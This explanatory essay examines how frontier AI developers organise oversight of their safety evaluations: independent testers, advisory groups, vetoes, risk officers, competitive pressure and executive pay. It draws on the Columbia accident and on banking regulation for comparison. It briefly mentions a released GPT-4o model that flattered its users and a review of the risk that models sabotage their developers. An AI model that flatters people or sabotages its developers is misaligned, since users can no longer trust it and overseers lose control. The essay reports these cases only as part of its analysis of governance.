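**Who has an audit function now.** Large listed companies have long had internal auditors, and Schuett counts Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet among them. But the auditors of big technology companies often neglect the harm that AI could do to society. In the later paper, revised in 2024, Schuett concluded from public information that frontier AI developers did not seem to have an internal audit function of the kind described above, though they might have one under another name. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework does not mention one. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does a little of the same work. It looks for flaws in the company's own alignment research, and in 2025 it published a critical review of Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. This is useful, but a research team is not an auditor that reports directly to the board.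 No leading AI developer has publicly described a dedicated auditor of its safety evaluations who answers to the board rather than to management.

### The Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning from orbit on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, traced the physical cause to a piece of insulating foam that had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and broken open the front of the left wing. The Board thought NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

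NASA's safety representatives attended the meetings about the debris strike on the space shuttle Columbia, but they did not question the analysis. Engineers saw the strike on film the day after the launch and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but their managers did not pursue the requests. Without pictures, the engineers could not show that the wing had a hole. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal rule is to prove that it is safe.

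The Board's explanation was mostly structural. The shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it, so they too were under cost and schedule pressure. They also lacked the people and tools to do their own detailed analysis. A safety officer who disagreed had to argue in committee against engineers who nearly always knew more. The safety office at NASA headquarters had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

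Schedule pressure had already affected how managers treated the foam. NASA was trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank had come off during another shuttle's ascent. Managers did not label this an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required a formal resolution. The deadline they set for studying it eventually fell after Columbia's launch.

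The Board recommended an independent technical authority made up of engineers. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

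So the Board wanted technical experts to have the power to define the question and to be paid from outside the programme. Just moving the safety staff further from the programme would have left them as ignorant as before.

NASA had already ignored part of this advice after the Challenger accident of 1986. A presidential commission had called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, and NASA created the office but left safety staff in the field dependent on the programmes for money. After the Columbia accident, it went further and set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began running the authority through the engineering departments of NASA's space centres, which are separate from the programmes.

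Soon after the new arrangement began, the chief engineer and the head of safety both formally recommended against a shuttle launch planned for the summer of 2006, because foam on another part of the tank might break off. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that a crew with a damaged shuttle could wait on the space station for rescue. The shuttle returned safely.

The safety staff were silent in 2003, but three years later the head of safety gave the decision-maker a written objection. That was a large improvement, although it didn't change the decision. The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew, but this can't be credited to the reorganisation alone, because NASA had also redesigned the tank and begun to inspect the heat shield in orbit.

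### Can testers be too far away?

Columbia's safety staff had too little independence and too little knowledge. A company that makes its testers more independent can easily leave them knowing less. Builders know which prompts, tools and settings bring out a model's full ability. Testers from another department have to learn this, usually in a hurry, and if they fail to bring out that ability, a low score is worse than no score because it falsely reassures people. Some of the best evidence doesn't come from tests. To judge whether its models can speed up AI research dangerously, Google DeepMind may also look at how much they have sped up its own research, which only insiders can report.

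Separate testers also depend on what the builders choose to show them, and Schuett notes that a second line may not realise this. Internal auditors in other industries have a reputation for arriving too late, and some have sided with the managers they were meant to watch. Outside auditors may lack context, and companies may not want to tell them about research in progress.

The earlier example of a release decision shows roughly how much less separate testers can know about a model and still be the better choice. In that example, a test that caught 80% of hazardous models was worth about 3.4 to the company. If the builders run it and explain away half of all alarms, it is worth only 1.7. Suppose separate testers know the model less well and catch just 50% of hazardous models, with the same rate of false alarms, but executives act on every alarm. Their test is worth about 1.9, and they remain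 the better choice as long as they catch at least 47% of hazardous models.

That margin is large, but it disappears if executives dismiss half of the separate testers' alarms as well. The value then falls to about 0.9, and the company would have done better to leave the tests with the builders.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that a developer's evaluation of its own models is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". They give three reasons. Companies want to launch, so they design tests to confirm that a model is ready. Internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who will miss how a child or a confused elderly person might interpret a model's answer. Companies also test before release, but many harms build up over months of use.

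Only the argument about incentives is a reason to make testers independent. A company can fill gaps in its expertise by hiring child psychologists, for example, and an outside firm staffed by engineers would have the same gaps. Tests before release miss slow harms whether they are run inside or outside the company, so catching those harms requires continued monitoring after release.

The record shows that AI companies can act on their own safety tests, though the argument about incentives is strong. OpenAI's own testers triggered the security measures around GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's own tests led it to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Both decisions cost money. But OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o after its own expert testers had said that something felt off. Internal testing sometimes works, but companies sometimes launch despite testers' concerns, so it is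 worth keeping, with an outside check added.

Williams and Scurrell also cite aviation as an industry that does not let manufacturers vouch for themselves. In the United States, however, the Federal Aviation Administration lets approved employees of manufacturers such as Boeing do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, investigators found that this arrangement had exposed some of those employees to undue pressure, which supports the worry about incentives. Regulators accept the risk because the manufacturer has most of the people who understand the aircraft.

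Brundage and colleagues make a more modest claim than Williams and Scurrell. They hold that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess their own work, and they want auditors to see internal documents and interview staff. But they concede that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of these audits today. They also think it is not yet technically possible for an audit to rule out serious deception by the company. So outsiders can't be fully independent either, because they need the company's cooperation to see anything.

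In the arrangement most likely to work, the builders help elicit the model's abilities, since they are best at it. People outside the project hold the test questions, interpret the answers and report to someone with no stake in the launch. Google DeepMind's original scheme and the Columbia board's recommendation both came fairly close to this.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

A separate team also has to last. OpenAI has created several teams devoted to safety and broken up most of them within two years.

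OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its wider research.

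The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's members elsewhere. Brundage, who later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, wanted to publish more freely and to reduce the bias that came from working for a company. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

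Two later changes followed the same pattern. In 2025 OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team, which shaped ChatGPT's personality and worked on sycophancy, into the larger group that trains models after their initial training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff this would bring the work closer to core model development. In February 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team, formed in 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, and OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

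OpenAI's case for integration has some merit. A small research group that nobody consults achieves little, and people who work alongside the builders can change a model before it is finished. Moving the Model Behavior team might well help prevent another model as flattering as GPT-4o. But if the same people also judge whether a new version is too flattering, they will be judging their own department's work.

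Unlike these teams, OpenAI's Preparedness team exists mainly to test models before release. OpenAI set it up in October 2023 and has kept it. The team's first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other research in July 2024. By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the post, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it.

Six months after OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team, internal tests of GPT-6 Astra still led the company to restrict its own work. The break-ups are therefore weaker evidence about OpenAI's safety evaluations than the headlines suggested. They are more useful as evidence that safety teams have little protection, because executives could dissolve each group without showing that its work was finished, and the staff had no budget or reporting line of their own.

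## Who signs off and how results reach them

A testing team usually can't stop a release itself, even if it survives every reorganisation. It passes its findings to other people, who may be able to advise on the release, veto it or appeal against the decision.

An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore. A person with a veto must agree before the model can go to the next stage, so if they do nothing, the model stays where it is. A person who hears appeals can reverse someone else's decision, so if they do nothing, the release goes ahead.

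Suppose a chief executive, deciding alone, would wrongly approve 40 of every 100 hazardous models. A second officer judges no better, but makes mistakes independently. If the officer has a veto, only 16 hazardous models get through. If the officer can overturn approvals only on appeal, and only half are appealed, 28 get through. The number is also 28 if the officer is an adviser whose objections succeed half the time, so advice can still help. But if the officer always agrees with the chief executive, all 40 get through, whatever power the officer has.

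### Four companies

#### OpenAI

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people interpret them. A separate Safeguards Report covers the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can first ask for evidence that is slower and more expensive to gather, such as a laboratory study. It then recommends deployment, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes other safeguards if it finds the current ones inadequate.

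The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and can reject the SAG's recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". The group's role is advisory, and the leadership it advises appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The SAG is still the centre of the system. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had brought all its safety governance under the group.

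At OpenAI, appeals go to the board. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes how the company turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that year, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI (2025) adds that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a launch, so the directors have to know about a problem and choose to step in.

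OpenAI's directors have an unusual reason to intervene. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained a promise that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of 20 concessions.

OpenAI records the reports made to the SAG and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, within limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, also requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk. Staff must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This requirement is valuable because it gives later testers something specific to look for.

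The SAG can judge only the evidence that reaches it, and there is some doubt about who now prepares that evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*.

#### Anthropic

At Anthropic, experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the colleagues' comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, these two must agree on whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

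The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models. This matters because Anthropic publishes risk reports only every three to six months, and a model can launch in between. The officer therefore has a formal veto, but the policy has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

After they approve a report, they send it, with the internal comments, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Normally neither body has to approve the report, but both must if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create. A second veto makes sense here because that argument is so convenient for the company. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the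 judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer probably has a large say in whether a case needs the board's approval.

In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy. These powers do not let it reverse the decision.

Anthropic's written policy requires the most open record-keeping of the four. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and all staff with ordinary clearance get a version with few deletions. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The board gets a summary of such reports every quarter. This channel covers only breaches, so an employee who thinks the two executives followed every step but misjudged a result has no formal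 appeal.

#### Google DeepMind

Committees make the decisions at Google DeepMind. A forum called Launch Review approves model releases, while other forums review applications built on the models, according to Google (2026). An AGI Futures Council complements these forums and is made up of Google's senior managers and board members from its parent company, Alphabet. Google does not describe the council as having the power to reverse a launch.

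The company's safety councils are involved earlier. The February 2025 edition of the Frontier Safety Framework listed three as examples of bodies that could approve the response to a worrying result: the Responsibility and Safety Council, an AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model reached one of the framework's critical thresholds, Google could make it generally available only after the "appropriate" governance body found the safety case adequate. That body therefore had a veto, but Google didn't specify which body it would be.

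Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments now include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. An explicit decision leaves a record people can later check against what happened.

Google has also moved some of the people who might advise these bodies. In August 2026 it transferred its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear the team will lose access and independence. Global affairs looks after the company's legal and political interests, which bring their own pressures.

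#### Amazon

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, has the simplest reporting route. If a model exceeds a critical threshold, the evaluation team reports this to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Before the launch decision, senior leaders review the planned safeguards and the evidence that they work. Amazon promises not to deploy the model until its safeguards are adequate.

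Naming the recipients is an easy and useful precaution, because a result addressed to "leadership" can go unanswered while everyone assumes that someone else is handling it. Two of the three recipients work outside the model team. However, only a result above the threshold triggers the report. A borderline score, or one that the testers doubt, may never reach anyone outside the team.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | What is recorded |
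|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Reports to the group, its reasoning, justification for accepting risk |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve in special cases | Risk report and internal comments |
| Google DeepMind | Testers and safety councils | Launch Review forum | Unclear | Safety case, decision on acceptability |
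| Amazon | Evaluation team | Senior leaders | Nobody outside management named | Report to three executives, published model documentation |

At each of the four companies, executives who are also responsible for the company's success can ordinarily approve a launch without anyone else's consent. Somebody has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and executives know the most about both. But this arrangement makes it very important how well others challenge them before they decide.

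### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors have thought about this problem for longer than AI companies have. Banks use statistical models to approve loans, price investments and estimate losses, and a faulty model can be ruinous. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on this risk, known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. The regulators gave it three requirements:

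- **Incentive.** Challengers have more reason to find faults when they are separate from the developers, and when pay and company culture reward them for it.
- **Competence.** They need enough technical skill to analyse the model and criticise it.
- **Influence.** They need enough power to make sure that someone acts on what they find. This comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

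A challenger who lacks any one of these achieves little, even if the other two are strong. OpenAI's expert testers on GPT-4o were competent but had no influence. NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident sat in the meetings but lacked the means to challenge the engineers.

None of the four companies has clearly given all three to one person or group. OpenAI's SAG is probably the most competent, since its members work close to the models and can demand more evidence. But it can only persuade, and its members' incentives are mixed because leadership decides whether to reappoint them. OpenAI's board committee has formal power and a duty to put the mission first, but its members are part-time directors who may not know which questions to ask.

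Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more influence than any adviser, but the officer's incentives depend on their other job. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of its founders. Kaplan clearly had the competence and standing for the role, but he also had a large personal and professional stake in the models. SR 11-7 warned banks about giving a veto to someone in that position.

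A company can partly make up for this by combining people with different strengths. OpenAI, for example, could require its leaders to tell the board committee whenever they reject the SAG's advice. The group's expert advice would then reach people who can reverse the decision. The Preparedness Framework lets the committee ask for reports but doesn't require leaders to notify it of rejections. Adding this requirement would take very little effort and would leave the decision with the chief executive.

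Advisers with a veto may block too much, because people who can only say no get blamed for accidents but not for lost benefits. Colleagues may also start to hide things from them. Automatic notice avoids most of this problem because an executive can still overrule an overly cautious adviser, but has to be willing to defend the decision to the board.

### How the written policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The paper gives each company a score on every criterion, with reasons and quotations from its policy.

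Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Governance had the largest gap between the typical company and the best available practice. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practices would reach 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while parts of AI risk analysis still have to be invented, which would give companies less excuse for weak governance than for weak risk analysis.

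**Risk officers and internal auditors.** Eight of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

**Decision rules.** Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and the researchers often could not tell who made the final decision or could veto it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This also weakens board oversight, because directors will find it hard to say that management has exceeded a limit they never agreed on.

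The percentages depend heavily on the criteria. All six researchers had worked at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes stricter risk management for AI, and they based the criteria on a framework that SaferAI staff had helped to write. A company could reasonably reject some of the criteria or weight them differently, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean it does a third of what is necessary. The comparisons between companies and the missing roles are more informative than the totals.

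Stelling and colleagues also caution that documented commitments may not match practice, and companies have since done both less and more than their scores suggested. Anthropic had the highest score, but within three months it withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI scored zero for having a risk officer, but the following August it restricted its own work on GPT-6 Astra because of a test result.

Outsiders can't tell from a policy whether a report arrived before everyone had settled on a launch date, whether the risk officer has ever refused a release, or what happened afterwards. They would learn much more from figures on how often advisers recommended against a launch and how often executives agreed. Those figures would still need careful interpretation, because an adviser who never objects may be approving launches without scrutiny, or may work so closely with the builders that the builders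 fix problems before asking for approval.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banking has better evidence on whether a strong risk officer makes a difference, because there are many banks and their losses are public. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 large, publicly listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010.

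They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Part of it measured the standing of the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The rest measured the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Pay is a crude measure, but it is harder to fake than a job title. A bank that pays its risk officer a small fraction of what it pays the head of trading shows that it expects the head of trading to prevail when the two disagree.

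Banks with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher operating profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, banks with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

This doesn't prove that the risk officers prevented the losses. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, and the bank would then have done well even without the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks, such as a long tradition of prudence. But this method can't account for a change of attitude that leads a bank to strengthen its risk management and cut its risks at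 the same time. The index also combines several features, so the study can't show how much difference a veto makes beyond that of high pay or an active committee.

The result may not fully apply to AI companies. A bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when its loans go bad, so its directors have a financial reason to want a strong risk officer. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company, so an AI company's board may be less inclined to appoint a strong officer or to back one. The study is still the best available evidence that an officer's standing matters as well as the existence of the post, and it is a reason to ask how an AI company's safety officer compares with the head of research in rank and pay.

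### Making results usable

A person with a veto still has to understand the result. In the earlier example, the test caught 80% of hazardous models, but an alarm meant only a 47% chance of a hazard. An executive who hears only that the test is "80% accurate at catching hazards" may take an alarm to mean an 80% chance. Reporting counts instead of percentages makes this mistake less likely. Out of 100 models, 8 hazardous ones and 9 safe ones set off the alarm, so only 8 of the 17 alarms are real.

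The executive who believes the 80% figure will be too cautious at first. After a few false alarms, the same executive may decide the test is broken and ignore the next alarm, even though the test is performing as its designers expected.

Google DeepMind guarded against this by briefing its Responsibility and Safety Council before the first Gemini scores came in. The timing of the briefing matters more than its content. A council member who asks whether a test is realistic before seeing the result is probably trying to learn something, but the same question can be a way of dismissing a bad score if it comes the day after the result and a week before a launch. If earlier doubts are on record, the council can tell them from convenient new ones. The drawback is that testers who brief the council also shape its view of their own tests, so somebody else should explain the tests' weaknesses.

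Decision-makers also need to know which conclusions a test can support. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it. A high score on such a test takes away a reason to think the model is safe, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Executives will be too alarmed if a summary reports that score as a "fail", and may not be alarmed enough if it calls the score "inconclusive".

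Each summary also leaves out some detail as results move up to senior staff. For example, the person who ran a test may know that two of its ten tasks were faulty, but the team's report puts this in a footnote and the chief executive's slide shows only the score. Anthropic's procedure guards against this by sending the critics' comments with the risk report, first to the two executives and then to the board and the trust, so directors can read objections in the critics' own words.

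Early notice also helps. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each of its critical capability levels, to warn that a model may reach the level before the next scheduled assessment (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). A council that hears about a problem at that point can still order better safeguards, but one that first hears just before launch can only approve the model or delay it.

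### The GPT-4 test in India

All of these arrangements assume that somebody submits the model for approval. In late 2022 that seems not to have happened. OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Roose's source, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. Kokotajlo also said that when the board learned of the tests, from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, it did nothing to stop a wider release.

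Microsoft at first denied it. A spokesman told the newspaper that the tests in India had not used OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. After the article appeared, the company corrected itself, saying it had run a small trial that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand. OpenAI responded in general terms, saying it was proud of its safety record.

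Kokotajlo's account of the bypass was second-hand, but Microsoft's correction confirms the main point. His claim that the board then took no action is supported only by his word. There is no public evidence that the trial seriously harmed anyone.

OpenAI's directors did not hear about the trial through any formal channel either. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), they found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. Even a board with the power to reverse any decision can't use that power reliably if it learns of decisions by chance.

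The safety board's approval was a promise between two companies, and Microsoft already had the model, so it was physically able to run it without approval. A company can make a sign-off harder to skip by building it into its release software, so that the servers can't run a new model for outside users until the approver has entered a decision. When a partner runs the model on its own servers, the developer has to get that approval before handing over the weights, because afterwards the partner controls the launch.

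## What people inside gain or lose by acting on a bad result

A company can build a sign-off into its release software, but the person who signs off still has to be willing to refuse. The product lead, the tester, the chief executive and the company itself each stand to lose something different by acting on a bad result, whether that means refusing a release or giving the warning that leads to a refusal. The loss usually comes sooner than any benefit and is more certain.

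A product lead who delays a launch over a bad evaluation result misses a date that everyone knows about. If the delay prevents an accident, nobody sees the accident, so the product lead gets no credit for preventing it. The easiest course is to explain the result away or patch the model just enough to keep the date.

A tester has no launch to protect but works with people who do. A tester who raises a false alarm is blamed personally, but if the tester keeps quiet and the model does harm, everyone who approved it shares the blame. Testers may also own shares in the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves if the whole staff is rewarded for a release or a rise in the company's market value. If a delay lowered the share price by 2%, a tester with $2 million in shares would lose $40,000. Colleagues with similar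 holdings would lose as much and may know who caused the delay.

The chief executive answers to investors and may have little to lose from a bad release, like the decider in the earlier example who bears a tenth of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) judges that managers probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that each generation of models released without catastrophe also makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. If skipping a test causes a serious accident in 2% of releases, an executive who skips it ten times in a row still has an 82% chance of seeing no accident, and most people would then conclude that the test was unnecessary.

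### What staff have told interviewers

Most of the evidence on these pressures comes from interviews with people who do "responsible AI" work, which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Two of the most detailed studies came out before the first frontier safety policies.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations, and some risked their careers to investigate possible bias in models that were about to launch. Employers most often measured the interviewees on work that brought in revenue. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020.

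For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked mainly on responsible AI. Product teams were usually friendly to them but resisted when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Companies judged teams on metrics such as revenue or monthly users, so promotions depended on those. One former intern had worked on slowing down parts of a platform to reduce harm. His team had to show that the company would lose more money without the change than with it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Another interviewee had started his company's AI ethics work and then quit, because he expected to become the person who told teams to cancel a launch and had no protection if they turned on him.

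Some interventions succeeded, and staff had better experiences when they reviewed a product at the design stage, while it was still easy to change, or when they presented a problem as one of product quality. So the product lead's resistance depends a good deal on how hard the product is to change at the time.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore be missing the people under the most pressure. But people with a grievance may have been keener to talk, so it is hard to know which way the sample is biased.

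Newer research covers far more people and finds much the same. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Leaders frequently pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The review also found progress, including more dedicated posts, mandatory checklists and internal audits. This much agreement is hard to dismiss, but most of the studies record what practitioners said about their employers, and only two ran controlled experiments.

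The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductors and research. The engineers could identify the risks and name the safeguards they wanted, but many felt unable to put those safeguards in place. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said the engineers worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". The university does not give the number of interviewees.

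Few of these people tested frontier models for catastrophic dangers. Staff who do that are officially employed to find bad news, so they should be better protected than a volunteer. In December 2024 Mint quoted Logan Graham, who ran the 11-person team at Anthropic that tests for such dangers, as saying that he had never felt a conflict between financial pressure and the company's safety promises. But when his team tested an upgraded Claude Sonnet 3.5 that October, a higher danger rating would have delayed the model, because some of the protections required at that rating were not ready.

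In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the outside evaluator Apollo Research, said that without hard constraints companies can easily fall into "motivated reasoning" to justify cutting tests short to keep up with competitors. Both men could be right, because motivated reasoning rarely feels like a conflict to the person doing it. A sincere denial is therefore weak evidence that it isn't happening.

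### The race between companies

A simple game shows why the company as a whole also has a reason to cut testing short, even if its leaders would rather not.

Two companies of equal size each earn 10 from their customers. If one cuts its testing short while the other tests fully, it launches first and takes customers worth 4 from its rival. Each company that cuts testing also raises the risk of an accident, which would damage trust in the whole industry. That added risk has an expected cost of 3 to each company.

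| | B tests fully | B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **A cuts testing short** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between testing fully and cutting tests. If B tests fully, A gets a payoff of 11 by cutting and 10 by testing fully. If B cuts, A gets 4 by cutting and 3 by testing fully. Cutting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both cut and get 4, although both would prefer to test fully and get 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause has the same structure.

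A company gains by cutting its testing only because the customers it wins are worth 4 and it loses 3 from the extra risk. If cutting also brought an expected loss of 2 from fines, higher insurance premiums or lost contracts, the company would get 9 instead of 11 when its rival tested, and 2 instead of 4 when its rival cut. Full testing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Customers and regulators have this kind of influence. Deng and colleagues found that work on making AI explainable gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted it, and that staff often used the threat of regulation to persuade their leaders. They also found that startups supported responsible AI less than large companies did, which fits the game, since losing customers hurts a small company more.

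Insurers could have a similar effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring frontier AI companies to carry insurance for catastrophic risks, so that insurers would insist on minimum safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks, along with audits, when they buy from these companies. But insurers have few past catastrophes on which to base their prices. A large enough disaster would also bankrupt the company and exceed its cover, so neither the company nor the insurer has a financial reason to care about harm beyond what it could pay for.

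The race also weakens if the companies can check on each other. Suppose A cuts its testing, B finds out after the launch, and B cuts its own from then on. A gets 11 once and 4 at every later launch, so over two launches it gets 15 instead of 20. The threat of B's response deters A as long as the companies expect to keep competing and neither knows which launch will be the last. It fails if A thinks the next model will put it permanently ahead, or if B can't tell what A did. At present B usually can't tell, because companies test in private and even auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception.

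This uncertainty also makes the race a convenient excuse, because an executive who cannot see a rival's tests can assume the worst about them. The 4 in the game is also only an assumption. If most customers would wait a month for a better-tested model, or if testers can work while engineers prepare the launch, a company loses little by testing fully and there is no dilemma. Companies do sometimes accept the delay. According to Mint, Anthropic held back its first model for more safety testing before releasing it in early 2023.

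### Pay and credit

One ethics worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues had once been told that everything would change if a chief executive made ethics a headline metric. Microsoft has tried something like this for cybersecurity. Since 2024, after several high-profile breaches, it has tied part of its top executives' pay to security.

Judging by the amounts, the incentive seems fairly weak. Windows Central reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, received $96.5 million for the 2025 financial year, about 22% more than the year before, with around $84 million of it in shares. According to AllMind AI, Microsoft put his operational performance at 151.67% of target and paid him a cash bonus of $9.56 million. That score covers more than security, so it does not show how he did on security alone. Even if the whole bonus had depended on security, only about a tenth of his pay would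 have been tied to it. The shares were worth almost nine times as much as the bonus, and their value depends mainly on Microsoft's growth.

There is little evidence on whether the change made Microsoft safer. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* reports "significant progress" in its security programme, but this is the company's own assessment, and it made many other changes at the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have announced a similar link between executive pay and safety evaluations.

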